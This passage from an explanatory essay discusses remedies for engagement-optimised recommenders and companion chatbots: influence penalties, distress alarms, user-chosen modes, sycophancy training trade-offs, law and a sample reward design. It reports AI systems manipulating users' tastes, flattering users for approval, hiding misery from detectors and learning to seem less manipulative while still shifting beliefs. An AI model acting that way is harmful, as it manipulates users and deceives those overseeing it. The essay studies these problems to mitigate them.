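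The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, but the value of the recommendations, judged by users' current tastes, fell by 30%. The drop was 14% when the recommender learned from the researchers' model of users instead of from the simulated users. A company would notice either drop. The simulation was also set up so that manipulating users was possible and rewarded, so it can't show how often real recommenders manipulate people.

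The choice of baseline largely determines what the penalty forbids. If the baseline is a person's starting tastes, the penalty applies to every change, including a new love of jazz. Carroll and colleagues would ideally have used the way someone's tastes would develop with access to all content and full control over what to look at. Nobody has data on such people, so they used the tastes that users would develop if recommendations were random. This baseline allows for ordinary change, but a random feed also influences people.

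In the later paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues use a system that does nothing as the baseline. This is easier to imagine for a chatbot, and a company could approximate it with people on a waiting list. But if a lonely man joins a choir and would have stayed at home without the chatbot, his joining counts as influence under this baseline. The strictest version forbids any departure from the baseline, and in most of the paper's examples it allows only doing nothing.

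A company might instead penalise replies that look manipulative. But *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) compared prompts from existing frameworks for detecting manipulation and found that the results did not correlate with how far people's beliefs shifted. A chatbot trained against such a detector might learn to sound less manipulative while changing people's minds as much as before.

### Using feeling as an alarm

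Instead of keeping a feeling within a band, a designer can penalise it only when it falls below a limit. If V is the estimated valence, T the limit and k the size of the penalty, the term is

−k × max(0, T − V)

The language tutor in the earlier example could offer praise (valence 0.9), a joke (0.6) or a harder word (−0.1). If T is −0.5, none of these incurs a penalty, so the tutor can choose based on what the child is likely to learn and gains nothing by making her laugh. It would still incur a penalty for making her miserable enough that her valence fell below −0.5.

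Even this term gives the system an incentive to hide misery from the detector, for instance by changing the subject when someone mentions a bad week. An alarm that is kept out of the reward avoids this problem. Anderson and colleagues suggest watching for rising distress, repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty on weak evidence, disrupted sleep or work, and dependence on the chatbot for ordinary decisions. When the alarm is triggered, the chatbot could slow down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help. It would suggest outside support only if milder steps failed.

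False alarms limit how forceful the response can be. Suppose 20 conversations in 1,000 involve serious distress, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It raises 65 alarms, of which 16 are correct. That is accurate enough to justify a gentle question but not a call to the user's family. Anderson and colleagues report no trial of such an alarm.

### Letting users choose

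Users can correct a system only if they know its objective. In Denisova and Cairns's experiments, telling players about difficulty adjustment did not spoil its benefit. A game could therefore disclose the adjustment and its purpose, and include a switch to turn the adjustment off.

Anderson and colleagues want chatbot providers to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode optimised for long-term well-being. The user would also choose the chatbot's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with the user, and a coach challenges the user when it matters. Someone drafting an angry email could ask the concierge to polish it or ask the coach whether to send it. When the chatbot disagrees, it would give a brief reason based on the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or change its role.

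They would leave ordinary training in place for coding, summaries and other tasks where people can judge the answer at once. Some developers might prefer to add the roles as settings without changing the training. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for immediate approval would keep working against those settings. That seems likely, given how the reward for hearts affected even ordinary greetings, but nobody has tested the complete proposal.

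Users can also steer a system through their behaviour. Shirali gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but finds a favourite singer hard to switch off. The service earns more when she listens for longer, so it plays the singer. When other listeners' habits also favour the singer, she will refuse those songs only if she looks far enough ahead:

horizon > b / (b − a)

Here b is the value to her of a calm piece and a is the value of the distracting one. If they are worth 5 and 4, she must care about more than the next five recommendations, and if they are worth 5 and 4.9, more than the next 50. People therefore have the most trouble correcting a system whose suggestions are only slightly worse than what they want.

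A button for signalling disinterest, which costs a little effort c, reduces the requirement to

horizon > (b − (a × s − c)) / (b − a)

where s is the time she spends on a calm piece divided by the time she spends on a distracting one. If the times are four and ten minutes, s is 0.4. With c at 0.1 and the original values of 5 and 4, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. The button helps because she can express her preference without giving up everything she enjoys now.

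This result comes from a mathematical model that assumes users know what is good for them and the service interprets their strategy correctly. The button also leaves the work to the user. Changing the service's objective would help people who are too tired at midnight to think about next week's recommendations.

### The charge of paternalism

All of these remedies can seem paternalistic, because someone other than the user decides that a pleasant reply or another round isn't good enough. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that a well-being mode has to reflect some view of a good life, and that a coach that keeps pushing back can become coercive. People may also find such a chatbot moralising and stop using it.

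They reply that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and can leave at any time. They add that some paternalism remains, because defaults, labels and screen design still steer people. They want outsiders to audit those choices too. On privacy, they propose voluntary follow-ups that collect as little data as possible, and they point out that companies already optimise for engagement data that nobody audits.

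This answers the charge for people who turn the mode on, but leaves a hard case. In the later paper, Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she asks it to ignore that and order fast food. If she can always overrule the assistant, it can't refuse her as she first asked, but if she can't, it holds her to a wish she may have good reason to drop.

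A waiting period chosen in advance might be a fair compromise. Alice could end the arrangement with a day's notice, which would protect her from a craving without holding her to a diet she chose last year. Choosing the mode raises a similar problem, since the people who most want constant reassurance may be the least likely to choose a coach. Companies therefore can't use an optional mode to excuse a manipulative default.

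### When the correction goes too far

Penalizing a chatbot for giving in to users can also make it resist valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested separately how models respond to pressure and to evidence. In one test, a model that had answered correctly faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer without offering evidence. In the other, a model that had answered wrongly received a note with relevant evidence. A good model should keep its answer in the first test and change it in the second.

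The researchers trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on four sets of questions. In the clearest failure, training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure on a fact-checking task reduced unjustified surrender by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced justified corrections by 48.9 to 53.7 points, depending on whether the evidence came as a reference note or as the user's own claim. Training only for justified updating could make models surrender more often. On math questions, it raised justified corrections from reference notes by 15.0 points but also raised surrender to pressure by 11.7 points.

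Training for both abilities at once helped, but they failed to improve together in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The successes show that developers don't always have to choose between them. After joint training, Llama 3.1 surrendered 46.9 points less often on questions about little-known people and things, and accepted good evidence at least 13.5 points more often.

Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain why suppressing one affects the other. Larger models may separate the two behaviours better. Before any of this training, all four models were also less willing to accept evidence when the user presented it as a personal claim. That would be a serious fault in a companion chatbot, because the user is often its only source of information. A woman who says "I forgot to mention that he apologised" has supplied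 new evidence, and a chatbot that treats it as pressure will give her worse advice.

### What companies say and what the law restricts

OpenAI stated in August 2025 that it judges ChatGPT less by time spent or clicks than by whether people leave having done what they came to do. It said it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection.

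Both statements reject engagement for its own sake, and Anthropic's comes close to making endorsement the goal. But outsiders can't tell from a stated aim which numbers a company uses in training. Han and colleagues, writing about Meta's chatbot, list retention, engagement and trust as future targets for the method they used on hearts. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode is optimised for, so that outsiders can compare the claim with the model's behaviour.

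The law restricts some uses of inferred feeling, but mostly marginal ones. Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover a game that tracks a player's face at home, or a chatbot that estimates mood from typed words. The Act also bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban could cover a chatbot that persuades someone to do something dangerous, but it is unlikely to cover a puzzle game that adds a few rounds.

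Two American states have laws that directly regulate companion chatbots, but neither law regulates what developers may use as a training reward. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. New York requires regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human, while California requires a disclosure where users could be misled, and reminders to take a break for users known to be minors. An earlier version of the California bill would have restricted giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, but legislators removed that part.

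### One choice of remedies for a companion chatbot

Take the companion chatbot from the previous section, whose purpose is to leave people less lonely after a month without reducing their contact with friends. The company still wants to train it on hearts. It could set the reward for each reply to a helpfulness score, H, plus a small bonus for predicted hearts, L:

reward = H + 0.1 × min(L, 1)

The bonus applies only if H is at least 0.5. A man writes that a friend hasn't answered his messages for three days, and he asks whether to end the friendship. The scores below are invented.

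| Reply | H | L | Simple sum | Proposed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him he deserves better and should end it | 0.3 | 0.9 | **1.2** | 0.3 |
| Sympathises and suggests ringing the friend | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | **0.65** |
| Wishes him a lovely day and says goodbye | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A weight of 0.1 would have been enough to change the winner here, but the other limits protect against larger mistakes. If the weight were the only limit and the heart model wrongly gave the first reply a score of 20, that reply would still win with a total of 2.3. The helpfulness requirement removes its bonus, and the cap of 1 limits the effect of similar errors on replies that meet the requirement. The company would still need to check that its helpfulness score doesn't reward flattery, and that the chatbot changes its advice when the man adds that his friend is in hospital.

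This reward covers only single replies, so the company would also run the follow-up test from the previous section. It would not train on the answers until it knows how well they predict lasting benefit. The comparison group in that test could serve as the baseline for measuring influence. A penalty on predicted changes in taste would be premature, because researchers have tested it only on simulated users.

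The company would use signs of distress to prompt a check-in, never as a reward signal. Users would choose between a companion that mainly listens and one that challenges them. A plain notice would explain that hearts affect training, and a button marked "this isn't helping" would let users object without leaving.

The company should expect fewer hearts than an aggressive version would get, and perhaps fewer return visits. If, after a month, people on the new version are less lonely than the comparison group and see their friends just as often, the company has a good reason to keep the bonus. If only the hearts have increased, it should remove the bonus.
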